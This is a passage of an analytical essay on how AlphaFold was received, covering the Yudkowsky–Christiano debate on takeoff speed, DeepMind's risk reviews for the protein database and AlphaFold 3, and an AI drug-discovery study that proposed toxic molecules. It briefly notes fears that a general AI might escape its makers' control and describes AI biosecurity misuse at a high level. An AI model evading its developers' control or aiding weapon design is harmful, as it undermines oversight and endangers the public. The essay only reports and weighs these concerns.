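Alphabet owned both DeepMind and Google, so the celebrated result and the scandal came from the same corporate group within days of each other. Clark wrote about them separately, and there was no obvious reason to join them. Gebru and her co-authors were worried about language systems that companies were already releasing to the public, and AlphaFold was not one of these. The example adamShimi had given of an advance that did raise the risk from AI was also a language model, GPT-3. People worried about extinction and people worried about bias and corporate power often disagreed about the main danger, but in these two cases at least, both were worried about language models.

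Clark's newsletter had a regular section on why results mattered, and he often used it for bad news. His silence there therefore means more than that of a science reporter on a short deadline, though a single issue doesn't show everything he thought.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on sudden progress

About ten months after the contest, AlphaFold became evidence in an older dispute, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson on the future of AI. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades. Yudkowsky thought that one system might become enormously powerful in a very short time.

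Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, held a view closer to Hanson's, though he expected much faster change. He argued that companies will try hard to make AI useful, so before anyone has an incredibly powerful system, somebody will have a slightly worse one that is already transforming the economy. He forecast that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and growth was 3 or 4 per cent when he made the argument, so if he is right, people will get an unmistakable economic warning.

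In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a hostile commentary on this forecast. He and Christiano then argued about it for several hours in an online chat, which they published that November (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Yudkowsky listed cases in which progress had not been smooth, including the first nuclear weapons, AlphaGo, and the difference between chimpanzees and humans. He included AlphaFold 2 because it had shocked protein scientists even though AlphaFold 1 had already shocked them. He said that its parts might each have precedents in AI research, but that only DeepMind knew how to combine them. In his view, Hanson's way of thinking implied that somebody else would already have had a system 90 per cent as good, and nobody did. He wrote that the people who found Christiano's essay convincing were the sort who get "caught flatfooted" by results like this one.

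He also argued that AlphaFold had barely affected the world outside science. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the time before it could be sold was spent getting permission. A large jump in AI capabilities may therefore cause no jump in the economy. If that is typical, the warning Christiano was counting on might never come, and business would go on as usual until an AI could get around the bureaucracy.

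Christiano answered that jumps like AlphaGo happen when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had set the standard. They should become rare in any area that already attracts enormous sums, because the easy gains there are gone. He did not know what AlphaFold was good for, and guessed that its value was "pretty small". A system worth far more than it had cost to develop would surprise him, but even a return of ten times the cost would not, in a case that Yudkowsky had picked because it went well. In the comments, his example of a truly crazy event was somebody spending a billion dollars and then earning a hundred billion a year.

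The contest scores partly support both Christiano and Yudkowsky. After a decade with little change, the best results on the hardest proteins began to climb steeply in 2018, when DeepMind first took part. The trend broke when a large laboratory arrived, as one would expect from Christiano's account. But the experts who watched this happen in 2018 still did not foresee the 2020 results, so Yudkowsky's remark about a shock after a shock is accurate. Experts who had not adjusted after one surprise might well not adjust after the next.

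Both men could accept all of this, because they disagreed about whether the path to dangerous AI would be crowded. Christiano expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars in the relevant technology by the time dangerous AI arrived. Yudkowsky replied that many inventions come from a corner of a large field where few people are working. Plenty of money was going into vehicles when the Wright brothers built their airplane. Protein structure prediction in 2018 was such a corner, with small academic groups and one rich newcomer, so AlphaFold is good evidence that jumps happen in corners but little evidence about whether general AI will come from one.

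Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky claimed credit for surprises he had not predicted. He admitted that he often saw results that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but said he saw more evidence against it, and he wanted forecasts that would guard against hindsight. They took a long time to find a question on which they differed, and eventually chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Both thought it unlikely that AI would be capable of a gold medal by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16 per cent chance and Christiano, after revising his figure, about 8 per cent. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. The event was about twice as likely on Yudkowsky's estimate as on Christiano's, so someone who had thought the two equally good forecasters should now favour Yudkowsky modestly, by about two to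 one.

Although the exchange was heated, neither suggested that AlphaFold itself was dangerous. Yudkowsky, who was as frightened of AI as anyone, used it as an example of how suddenly progress can come. In 2020, dxu had called it a reason for shorter AI timelines on the same grounds.

### The kind of AI that critics want

Other critics of the AI industry came to see AlphaFold as an example of AI done properly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of large language models, made this argument in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*. He wrote it in October 2024, the week Geoffrey Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks and Hassabis and Jumper shared the chemistry prize. Marcus took Hinton and Hassabis to represent two ways of building AI.

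According to Marcus, Hinton relies on neural networks for everything, while Hassabis is more willing to combine them with classical software that follows explicit rules, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI. Marcus pointed out that AlphaFold consists of a neural network designed for proteins, surrounded by conventional programs that search databases and combine information. He called the chemistry award the first Nobel Prize for neurosymbolic AI, and AlphaFold one of the two biggest contributions AI had made, along with web search. He wrote that language models had brought fame and money but had not solved any particular problem with great reliability. He added that they made things up, that nobody could see how they worked, and that they consumed huge amounts of electricity, water and data. He again contrasted AlphaFold with language models in an interview with Communications of the ACM,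 a computing magazine, where he argued that simply adding more data was no longer giving companies the results they expected.

Marcus overstates the contrast between AlphaFold and the systems he dislikes. Its network also learned by back-propagation, and much of AlphaFold's advantage in 2020 came from a better network, since rival teams could search the same sequence databases. AlphaFold's reliability may come less from combining two kinds of software than from the problem, which had checkable answers and a large archive of solved examples. A language model writing a legal letter or giving marriage advice has neither, and it is not clear that Marcus's approach would produce an AlphaFold for these tasks.

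Marcus's complaint was also about quality more than danger. Axios' *AI gets its Nobel moment* (2024) mentioned his contrast and noted that Hinton, the laureate whose approach he criticised, had left Google the year before so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, two physicists who lead the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, were among those who argued in 2025 and 2026 for "tool AI". They wanted people to build powerful systems for particular purposes and keep them under human control, instead of building general systems that act by themselves. Marcus objected to general systems because they worked badly, whereas advocates of tool AI feared that such systems would become dangerous by working too well. AlphaFold suits the case for tools because it does something no unaided scientist can do, but only when somebody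 gives it a sequence. People who want to stop general AI can also point to it as an example of AI they support.

This leaves the objection that James_Miller raised on the first day, that a successful tool draws money and talent into the whole field, including the part that worries people. DeepMind is a strong example because its declared aim was general AI, and AlphaFold made it more famous and more attractive to work for. Its skill at combining many techniques into one working system, which Yudkowsky thought only DeepMind had, can also be applied beyond proteins. Axios wrote that the prizewinners' ties to private companies reflected the enormous resources AI research now needs, and that some researchers feared the need for them would concentrate control of the technology in firms that put profit first.

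adamShimi answered that every AI advance has this effect and that a useful one is at least useful. That answer works for someone choosing between kinds of progress, but it is less satisfactory for advocates of tool AI, who don't want general systems to exist. They would need rules that prevent companies from building such systems, so that the money AlphaFold attracted could go only into more tools. Without those rules, a company that builds both tools and general systems can use its success with proteins to recruit for its work on general AI.

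The size of this effect is unknown. Neither James_Miller nor adamShimi offered figures, and the effect would be hard to measure because AlphaFold's fame grew in the same years as the boom in language models, which would have brought investors and researchers into AI anyway.

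## The protein structure database and DeepMind's risk review, 2021–2022

On 15 July 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold's method in Nature along with the source code, which scientists had pressed it to release at the 2020 contest. A week later it opened a free online database of predicted structures with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), an intergovernmental centre near Cambridge that maintains much of the world's biological data.

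If AlphaFold could help someone do harm, the launch of the protein structure database made that help available outside DeepMind. The company had consulted outside experts about this danger beforehand. The two launch announcements, EMBL-EBI's *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures* (2021) and Hassabis's *Putting the power of AlphaFold into the world's hands*, did not mention the consultation.

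### From 350,000 structures to 200 million

The database opened with over 350,000 structures. They covered nearly all of the roughly 20,000 human proteins and the proteins of 20 other organisms, including the mouse, the fruit fly and the parasite that causes malaria. Over the next six months the partners added proteins from organisms the World Health Organization considers priorities, bringing the total to almost a million. On 28 July 2022 they expanded the database to cover over 200 million proteins from about a million species, or nearly every protein in UniProt, the standard catalogue of protein sequences. By then, laboratories had solved about 190,000 structures.

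Anyone can search the database, copy from it and use the results commercially, so the announcements had something to celebrate besides the science. Edith Heard, the director general of EMBL-EBI's parent organisation, said in 2021 that AlphaFold had learned from public data, so it made sense for its predictions to be public. A year later, as Chemistry World reported, Hassabis called the enlarged database "our gift to humanity" on Twitter. Cosmos, an Australian science magazine, quoted Ewan Birney, EMBL-EBI's director, using almost the same phrase. Heard's argument makes the release look more like repayment. Either way, the story was now about generosity as well as discovery, which made it awkward to ask whether everyone should have access.

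Researchers took up the database quickly. The official press release for its expansion, *AlphaFold predicts structure of almost every catalogued protein known to science* (Stroe, 2022), reported that over 500,000 researchers from more than 190 countries had visited the database in its first year. It had reached a million users by January 2023, according to an EMBL case study reprinted in BioRN's *AlphaFold uses open data and AI to discover the 3D protein universe*. In September 2026 the home page of EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* listed over 260 million predictions, and *Yapay zekada biyoloji devrimi*, in the Turkish daily Cumhuriyet, put the number of researchers using AlphaFold 2 at more than three million. That last figure is for the system as a whole, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier counts for the database.

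### How many of the predictions are good

AlphaFold gives every amino acid in a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, which Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues (2023) explain how to interpret in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*. Above 90, the structure is usually accurate enough for detailed work, such as studying the site where another molecule binds. Between 70 and 90, the path of the chain is generally right. Scores from 50 to 70 call for caution. Stretches below 50 often have no fixed shape in reality, so a low score may reflect a real property of the protein.

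Accounts of the 2022 release disagree about how many of the 214 million predictions are good. Callaway (2022), in *'The entire protein universe'*, reports, citing EMBL-EBI, that about 35 per cent were highly accurate, meaning as good as an experimental structure, and "another 45%" were reliable enough for many applications. Cosmos also credits the institute and uses the word "another". The science writer Niko McCarty, in a newsletter on Asimov Press's site, took 45 per cent to be the whole usable share, including the best 35 per cent.

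Callaway reports that about 171 million predictions are usable and 43 million are not, while McCarty reports only about 96 million usable ones. The press release gives no shares. Two reporters who cite the institute both use the word "another" to add a second group of usable predictions to the first, so Callaway's total of 80 per cent is very probably right. In November 2022 the partners corrected about 4 per cent of the database because a numerical bug had spoiled those structures in the July release. AlphaFold had given the bad structures low scores, so its confidence measure still worked.

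### The review behind the release

DeepMind described its risk review in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022), a post its research and ethics staff published on 14 September. According to the post, the review began during preparations for the 2020 contest, when the team realised that AlphaFold might solve the problem. The team asked how the system could speed up biology, what unintended consequences it might have, and how to share it responsibly. Many of the possible risks lay in fields where DeepMind had little expertise, so it consulted more than 30 outside specialists in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other areas.

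One of the three themes the post reports from these conversations was deliberate or accidental harm. DeepMind says it started out cautious and considered how AlphaFold might combine with existing and future technologies. The discussions made it clearer that the system would not make it "meaningfully easier" to cause harm with proteins, because many practical barriers would remain. Future advances would need their own careful evaluation. Many of the experts argued strongly that a tool useful to so many branches of science would do the most good if access were free and wide.

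Another theme was confidence scores. DeepMind had considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions, but experimental biologists persuaded it to publish them with clear labels so that users could judge which parts to trust. The last theme was fairness between fields. The experts urged DeepMind to give direct help to researchers working on neglected tropical diseases, which mostly affect poor countries and attract little funding.

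The decision then went to DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, an internal body that meets every two weeks and includes machine-learning researchers, ethicists, and safety and security experts. The committee can suggest that a line of research change or slow down. It endorsed publishing the scientific papers with open code, offering a web page where anyone could paste in a sequence and get a structure, releasing the database, and partnering with groups working on neglected diseases and plastic waste. As of September 2022, DeepMind knew of no misuse or harm related to AlphaFold.

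"Meaningfully easier" is a claim about marginal risk, the difference one tool makes to someone who already has everything else available. That is a sensible way to judge AlphaFold. A person who wanted to use a toxic protein as a weapon would have to make it, keep it stable and deliver it, and knowing its shape helps little with any of those. However, the post doesn't specify what barriers the experts had in mind, name any of the 30, or report whether any of them disagreed. Neither the post nor the press coverage of the release pointed to a published version of the full assessment, if one exists. Outsiders have to take the conclusion on the word of the company that wanted to release the system, although many biologists would probably have reached the same conclusion on their own.

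All the expert advice in the post led DeepMind to share more than it might have, through free access, the inclusion of doubtful predictions and extra help for some users. The post lists no request to hold something back, not even one that DeepMind considered and refused. This could be because the system was safe, or because the summary left such requests out. The experts were also advising on a particular product, and none of the three themes addresses whether AlphaFold showed that AI in general was advancing faster than expected.

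DeepMind consulted the experts before the first release in July 2021. *AlphaFold reveals the structure of the protein universe* (Hassabis, 2022), a long post published on the day of the July 2022 expansion, described the consultation in one sentence. The fuller description came seven weeks later, 14 months after the code was released. A biosecurity specialist who disagreed with the finding therefore had no published reasoning to challenge while the decision was still open, and even the September description gave little of the reasoning.

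### TIME and the viral proteins

One journalist asked about danger before the expanded database opened. TIME's *Google's AI Lab, DeepMind, Offers 'Gift to Humanity' with Protein Structure Solution* begins with an Oxford laboratory that had tried for years to see a malaria protein clearly and succeeded with AlphaFold's help. Halfway through, it cites a recent study in which a company's drug-discovery software proposed toxic molecules after small changes. The journalist raised this problem with Hassabis and Birney at a press briefing two days before the launch.

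Hassabis said the assessment had found that the benefits "far outweigh any risks". He added that DeepMind had made some adjustments in response, to be "careful" with the structures of viral proteins. A spokesperson later corrected him, saying that DeepMind had left out viral proteins for technical reasons and that the experts' consensus was that AlphaFold would not meaningfully lower the barrier to causing harm.

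Hassabis described the omission of viruses as a precaution, which would mean the review had found something worth guarding against, while the spokesperson attributed it to a gap in the data. The difference matters because the omission is the only restriction on AlphaFold's output that anyone at the company publicly linked to safety. The September post, written to explain what the review had changed, does not mention viruses.

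Some evidence supports the spokesperson. Varadi and colleagues, who include Hassabis, Jumper and Birney, list viral proteins among the sequences that the database does not cover, along with chains that are too long or too short and chains with unusual amino acids. They call all of these "limitations" and say they are under discussion. Viruses are also awkward for AlphaFold because related sequences can be scarce, and because many viruses make one very long chain that enzymes later cut into separate proteins. The database limited most entries to 1,280 amino acids.

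But viruses can't have been left out because AlphaFold was unable to handle them. DeepMind had published predictions for coronavirus proteins in 2020, and other groups later used AlphaFold 2 to predict hundreds of thousands of viral structures. The database paper lists what was excluded without giving reasons. DeepMind could have had both a technical reason and the one Hassabis remembers. The technical reason seems more likely to have been the main one, and Hassabis may have been recalling a discussion of viruses that never had to become a rule.

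The omission would have been nearly useless as a safety measure anyway. Velankar, Kleywegt and Bateman of EMBL-EBI had pointed out in *AlphaFold protein structure predictions* (2021) that because the code was open, anyone could predict structures for newly discovered or artificial sequences. The omission limited only people who could search the database but could not submit a sequence through a web page.

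The AlphaFold database has since added virus proteins. In 2025 the University of Glasgow's *Scientists launch world's most comprehensive human virus protein database* said Viro3D, the university's own collection, was needed because general databases had excluded virus proteins or held only a few. The AlphaFold database then began to accept data from outside groups. In February 2026 it added Viro3D, which has over 85,000 proteins from more than 4,400 viruses. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database welcomes community datasets* also announces over 350,000 viral structures from a laboratory in Seoul.

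In September 2026 the database opened a Pandemic Preparedness Portal. Its new data include about 8,000 pairs of viral proteins that AlphaFold predicts, with high confidence, will bind to each other. Han, Narain and colleagues produced the data with co-authors from Google DeepMind and from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research. The abstract of their paper, *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*, presents the work as a contribution to global health security through vaccines and antiviral drugs. DeepMind was now helping to publish a category of data that its chief executive had once said it was being careful with.

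Cumhuriyet reports that a group in Hamburg tested 83 complexes of herpes virus proteins that AlphaFold had predicted with high confidence, and confirmed only 30 of them in the laboratory. This should temper the hopes for quick vaccines and the fears equally.

### Birney's balance and Hassabis's warning

Birney argued for openness, telling TIME that letting anyone look up a protein's structure was far less risky than letting anyone use a drug-discovery program, which can propose new molecules. He also argued that even if AlphaFold helped someone design a dangerous compound, it would help many more scientists design antidotes and vaccines. He said that those who might do harm were "a very small handful" and that the growth of human knowledge was a massive benefit.

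The argument that good users outnumber bad ones is weaker than the argument about what AlphaFold can do. A thousand careful scientists outweigh one malicious person only if each of them can do a limited amount of good or harm. The standard counterexample is a pandemic, in which one person could do more damage than all the others can repair. Even a vaccine that has already been designed takes months to test and distribute. Birney could still be right about AlphaFold, but only because it gives malicious users so little help, which is the claim the 30 experts endorsed. He was also a partner in the project, so TIME's readers heard the case for release from the two organisations behind the release.

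Hassabis was more cautious than his partner. He told reporters that open-sourcing was not a panacea and that, as AI moved into riskier areas of science, the whole community would need to consider other ways of giving people access, "not necessarily open sourcing everything", because that could enable bad actors. AI researchers had long shared their code routinely, and the head of a leading laboratory was now saying, at the launch of his most generous release, that this custom might have to end. According to Google DeepMind's *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024), the company consulted outside experts again before AlphaFold 3.

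Callaway's report also quotes Hassabis and another scientist from what appears to be the same press briefing. It explains well what the database would let biologists do, but it does not mention misuse. Callaway, at least, probably had the information to cover the subject, because Hassabis and Birney were discussing it with reporters.

### A proof point for something larger

DeepMind's posts presented AlphaFold as evidence about AI as well as about proteins. In 2021 Hassabis called it AI's most significant contribution to scientific knowledge so far. In 2022 he called it "the first big proof point of our founding thesis", that AI could dramatically speed up discovery and so advance humanity. He thought AI might suit biology the way mathematics suits physics, and described AlphaFold as a sign of much more to come. He listed climate science, quantum chemistry and nuclear fusion as further subjects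 for DeepMind.

Neither of his posts uses the phrase "artificial general intelligence", though the September post opens with the company's mission of "solving intelligence". TIME did use the phrase, writing that AlphaFold was good publicity for a company with that stated goal and that Hassabis had described scientific problems as necessary steps toward it.

TIME also reported that Google had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and that Alphabet had written off $1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts in 2019. DeepMind first made a profit, of $60 million, in 2020, entirely by selling its AI to other parts of Alphabet. TIME drew a political danger from this, reporting that some researchers feared AI could concentrate wealth and power in a tiny number of companies, even if it did accelerate science. The article did not mention that a general system might escape its makers' control, a possibility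 Chivers had raised in UnHerd in 2020.

Other reports had material for a story about the speed of AI but did not develop it. The World Economic Forum's *DeepMind has put almost every protein in the human body online*, a reprint of a July 2021 TechCrunch article, marvels at how sudden and complete the advance was, then turns to "the practical results that concern us today", meaning the database. It does not mention general AI, and neither do Callaway's story and Chemistry World's.

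This was a reasonable choice for reporters covering a database. But "proof point" and "a sign of much more to come" are forecasts, and a reader who believed them had reason to expect powerful AI in other fields sooner. Whether that is good news depends on the field and on who controls the system. DeepMind presented the forecast as good news, and of these reporters only TIME's examined it.

The connection between the protein work and general AI systems became more concrete in 2026, when Google DeepMind dispersed the AlphaFold team. According to KultureGeek's *Google DeepMind démantèle l'équipe AlphaFold pour accélérer sur Gemini*, most of the scientists behind the original papers had reportedly changed jobs within the past year. Several moved to projects in genomics, enzyme design and fusion that rely on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Others went to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery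 company, and Jumper announced that he was leaving for Anthropic. Pushmeet Kohli, a DeepMind vice-president who co-wrote the post on the risk review, said that the strategy had "evolved". Randolph's calmer explanation, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, is that the system had largely done the job it was built for and outside researchers were carrying the work forward.

In 2020, James_Miller worried that AlphaFold would draw talent towards general AI, and some of the people who built that narrow system did go on to build with general ones. Their move doesn't show that AlphaFold caused the boom in general AI, and many of those who moved were still working on science.

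### What a critic gave marks for

A few days after the 2022 release, McCarty compared six outlets' coverage of it and gave each a mark out of ten, hoping to improve his own writing. His comparison shows what a demanding reader of science news thought a good AlphaFold story should contain.

| Outlet | Mark | McCarty's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| New Scientist | 9 | Misleading headline, but original interviews about the database's deficiencies |
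| MIT Technology Review | 8 | Accurate, and explained why rarer proteins may be less reliable |
| NBC News | 7 | Careful to attribute the claims to DeepMind |
| Science | 6 | Brief and accurate, with little that was new |
| The Verge | 4 | Misleading headline, and quotations taken from the announcements |
| Nature | 3 | Wrongly said that the database covered nearly every known species |

Nature corrected its mistake the next day. The database covers nearly every organism whose protein sequences are known, which is a much smaller group. McCarty also objected to the claim that AlphaFold had "determined" 200 million structures, since laboratories had confirmed less than 0.1 per cent of that number. His own figure of 45 per cent was wrong, and he dated the database's first release to 2022 instead of 2021.

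He marked the outlets on accuracy and original reporting. Whether they asked about misuse did not affect their scores, and he did not include TIME, whose article would have tested whether he valued such questions. He considered AlphaFold the most useful demonstration yet of what AI could do. David Grainger of the drug company Centessa, the sceptic whom Chemistry World interviewed, also had doubts about accuracy. He had found predictions that were "unrecognisable" in the regions where a drug would have to bind, and he warned buyers to beware. As in the 2020 dispute over the word "solved", the critics wanted to know how good the predictions were.

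McCarty blamed working conditions for much of the poor coverage. He wrote that many science journalists produce about five short news pieces a day for low pay and often have no choice but to copy quotations from a press release. If he is right, coverage depends heavily on what the release contains. The 2022 release mentions plastic pollution, Parkinson's disease and honey bees but not risk, so a journalist with only an hour to write would have had to think of the subject unprompted.

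## AlphaFold 3 and the arrival of biosecurity concern, 2022–2026

In March 2022, journalists reported that a drug company had used its AI software to generate a list of poisons. They presented the research as a danger, though it was a much smaller project than AlphaFold, whose database grew to 200 million structures four months later. When Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it expected questions about misuse and published its answers the same day.

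### A drug-discovery program that listed poisons

Every two years, a conference in Switzerland considers what new technologies mean for chemical and biological weapons. Its organisers invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for medicines, to speak about how such AI might be misused. The company's researchers later admitted that they had never considered this before, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). To prepare the talk, they used their own software to propose toxic molecules. Within hours it had listed 40,000, including a known nerve agent and new molecules that looked even more toxic.

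The result was technically modest. The researchers made none of the molecules and had only the software's estimates of how toxic the new ones were. In *A different shade of grey*, a reply on his own blog, von Csefalvay (2022) wrote that almost anyone who had worked on computer-aided drug design already knew that people could misuse it this way. He thought it very unlikely that a chemical weapon proposed by AI would ever be more than a theoretical threat, because a list of molecules leaves most of the practical difficulties unsolved. He also thought that the researchers had offered remedies for a problem they had not shown to exist, and that alarming headlines might lead to rules that hampered research without making anyone safer.

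The paper became a warning mainly because Fabio Urbina and his three co-authors wrote it as one. They called their experience a "wake-up call" for colleagues in drug discovery. One of them, Filippa Lentzos, was an academic specialist in science and international security, and the conference had asked the company about danger in the first place. The result also included a large number and a weapon people had heard of. The entry in the OECD's public log of AI incidents is titled *AI System Generates 40,000 Potential Chemical Weapons in Hours* (2022), which could lead a hurried reader to imagine a stockpile.

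AlphaFold was a far bigger advance and received no such treatment, so the contrast seems to show how much a reception depends on who tells the story. But the comparison is imperfect, because the drug company's program proposes new molecules and AlphaFold does not, and a list of nerve agents would alarm people whoever presented it. It is clearer that this warning made others easier to raise. When TIME's journalist asked Hassabis about misuse that July, the example in the article was almost certainly the drug company's study.

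Urbina and his colleagues wanted funding bodies to ask applicants about wider impacts, universities to train computing students in ethics, and companies to have a hotline for reporting people who were trying to develop toxic molecules. They also suggested that developers offer their models through a public interface and hand over the code only on request, so that they could control how others used them. DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 in much this way two years later, but gave a different reason.

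### DeepMind's case that AlphaFold 3 was safe

DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, published AlphaFold 3 in Nature on 8 May 2024. Besides the shapes of proteins, the new version predicts how they fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. In the companies' own tests, it accurately predicted 76 per cent of interactions between proteins and small molecules, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier software. The figures for interactions between proteins and DNA were 65 and 28 per cent.

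These numbers come from Fortune's launch-day story by Kahn (2024), *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes*, which also has a section headed "Bioweapons worries". Kahn mentioned that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who had moved to Microsoft, had both warned that AI could make deadly pathogens easier to create. He also reported John Jumper's assurance that the benefits of AlphaFold 3 far outweighed any added risk. Kahn's long feature in 2020 had introduced AlphaFold as a follow-up to DeepMind's work on Go.

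Jumper based his assurance on a paper that Google DeepMind published the same day. Its eight authors, including Jumper and Pushmeet Kohli, concluded that the company could safely release AlphaFold 3. The prompt publication was an improvement on 2022, when the fuller account of the company's risk review appeared 14 months after the code.

They wrote that when DeepMind started to think about biosecurity in 2020, discussions of AI and biosecurity were rare and often involved only a handful of people. The record of that year supports this, since a LessWrong commenter's passing remark about biological weapons is almost the only mention of the subject. Urbina and Ekins, who worked with drug-discovery AI, had not considered how it could be misused until a conference asked them to.

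Biologists, however, had been worrying about the misuse of their own research for much longer. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) describes years of work by scientists and officials on "dual-use" research, which can serve both good and harmful ends, and argues that people who test AI models should borrow from it. The relevant expertise therefore existed in 2020, but not in the profession that was writing about AI.

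By 2024 AI biosecurity had become a prominent concern, more because of language models than because of AlphaFold. Researchers at DeepMind cite the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and the executive order that followed in October, both of which mentioned biosecurity. According to Pannu and colleagues, the order focused on very large general models, and the few published studies of AI and biosecurity also mostly tested language models.

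The order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10²³ calculations. This rule would probably not have covered AlphaFold 2, even though it was written three years after that model's breakthrough. If DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 200 graphics processors for three weeks (about 1.8 million seconds), and each processor did at most about 10¹⁴ calculations a second, the total was at most about 3.6 × 10²², roughly a third of the threshold. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

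#### More than 50 experts

Jumper told reporters that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts in biosecurity, bioethics and AI safety. According to the biosecurity paper, DeepMind consulted them "over the course of the AlphaFold development life cycle", which began years earlier, so the 50 presumably include the 30 or more who advised on the 2021 release. The number who studied AlphaFold 3 itself may be much smaller. As in 2022, DeepMind did not name the experts or report any disagreement among them. An internal team wrote the assessment with the experts' help, and the company's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed it.

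Nobody outside the company seems to have published a check on the result. Pannu and colleagues wrote that there were no published third-party biosecurity assessments of any AI model trained on biological sequences or structures, a category that includes AlphaFold 3.

#### Not a design tool

DeepMind researchers divided the worries about AI and biology into two kinds. People might use language models to get harmful information, or specialised biological models, especially design tools, to engineer something dangerous. The researchers wrote that AlphaFold was neither a language model nor a tool that could design a new protein, and that it needed "a distinct biosecurity approach".

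This describes the program correctly. But the authors also admitted that AlphaFold has "a shared intellectual lineage" with design models, because the breakthrough had helped that field progress. The link is fairly direct, since David Baker borrowed a network of this kind for his design software. Structural biologists who wrote to Nature about AlphaFold 3 listed protein design among the uses others had made of AlphaFold 2's open code, and counted it as a benefit of openness.

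A predictor is also useful for design without any changes, because designing a drug involves checking whether a proposed molecule would fit its target. Isomorphic Labs was already using AlphaFold 3 this way. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, an outside list of safety statements last updated in July 2025, says AlphaFold 3 "can be considered a protein design tool". The repository's makers were probably classifying programs by what people can do with them, and DeepMind by what they produce.

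The admission weakens DeepMind's case less than it might seem to, because helping a field progress is not the same as giving someone a weapon. But it does expose a gap in the method. A review of the risk added by one product does not count what that product contributes to the next one, made by somebody else. DeepMind seems to have known this, since it listed moving from single technologies to "suites of biotechnologies" among its remaining work.

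#### No material rise in risk

The central finding was that AlphaFold 3 brought no material increase in risk compared with other readily available structure predictors. DeepMind claimed a large gain in accuracy on the same day. Both claims can be true if a lack of accurate structures is not what holds back a malicious person. The chemist and blogger Derek Lowe supplied the best argument for this, although he was writing about medicine. Structure "does not take you directly to a drug", he wrote, or make a drug more likely to survive the bloodstream and the liver. If an experienced drug company with a good structure still has most of its work to do, a would-be poisoner has at least as much left. Pannu and colleagues also wrote that biological AI lacks data on what molecules do. A shortage of data on sequences and fixed structures, which AlphaFold provides, is less of a barrier.

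DeepMind's choice of comparison is more doubtful. The most obvious of the "readily available" predictors in 2024 was AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind had released. If a company compares each release only with what is already public, and each release then becomes public, small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any review finding a material rise. There is no sign that this has happened with structure prediction, but DeepMind's test could not have detected it.

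The paper's finding was that the model added no material risk beyond comparable tools. Jumper made a separate claim to reporters, that the benefits far outweighed the risk the model did add.

#### A few blocked viruses

In 2022 a DeepMind spokesperson insisted that viral proteins were missing from the AlphaFold database for technical reasons. In 2024 the company did impose one restriction for safety, blocking a small number of viral sequences on the AlphaFold Server, the website where outsiders could use the new model. It described the block as a way to learn how to screen requests in preparation for "future, more powerful" biological models. Neither the block nor the gap in the database would have offered much protection while AlphaFold 2's code was open.

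Even in DeepMind's paper on biosecurity, most of the concrete examples were of benefits. The paper defined biosecurity to include natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as weapons, and noted that pandemics have done most of the harm. On that definition, AlphaFold's contributions to research on cholera, tuberculosis and a malaria vaccine count as biosecurity. The paper also said that most publications on AI and biosecurity dealt with risks, "an imbalance that we would like to help address". The definition is a common one and the diseases are real, but the paper presented AlphaFold mainly as a contribution to medicine, and a reader who wanted to know about deliberate misuse had to look for it.

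### The quarrel over the code

The scientists who protested about AlphaFold 3 that month wanted more access to it, and hardly any of them said it was dangerous. DeepMind had not published the code, and its server limited users to ten predictions a day for non-commercial work. Users could choose only from a fixed list of small molecules, so they could not test the model on a new drug, although one of the paper's main claims was that the model could predict how drugs bind.

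Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for Nature. He asked repeatedly for the code and never received it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind* (2024). GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reports that he told the editors that publishing without the code would be a mistake, and that they did not send him the revised version. He and nine others then wrote an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, 2024), which more than 1,050 scientists endorsed. It says the paper disclosed enough for an announcement on a company's website but not enough for a scientific paper. Dunbrack and his colleagues worried that the cost of computing was leaving much research "in the hands of for-profit companies", but they did not mention misuse.

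Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal considers many factors when deciding whether authors must share their code, "including the potential implications for biosecurity". In such cases, she said, the journal looks for substitutes, such as the outline of the algorithms that DeepMind had supplied. She was describing a general policy and did not say that biosecurity had decided the AlphaFold 3 case.

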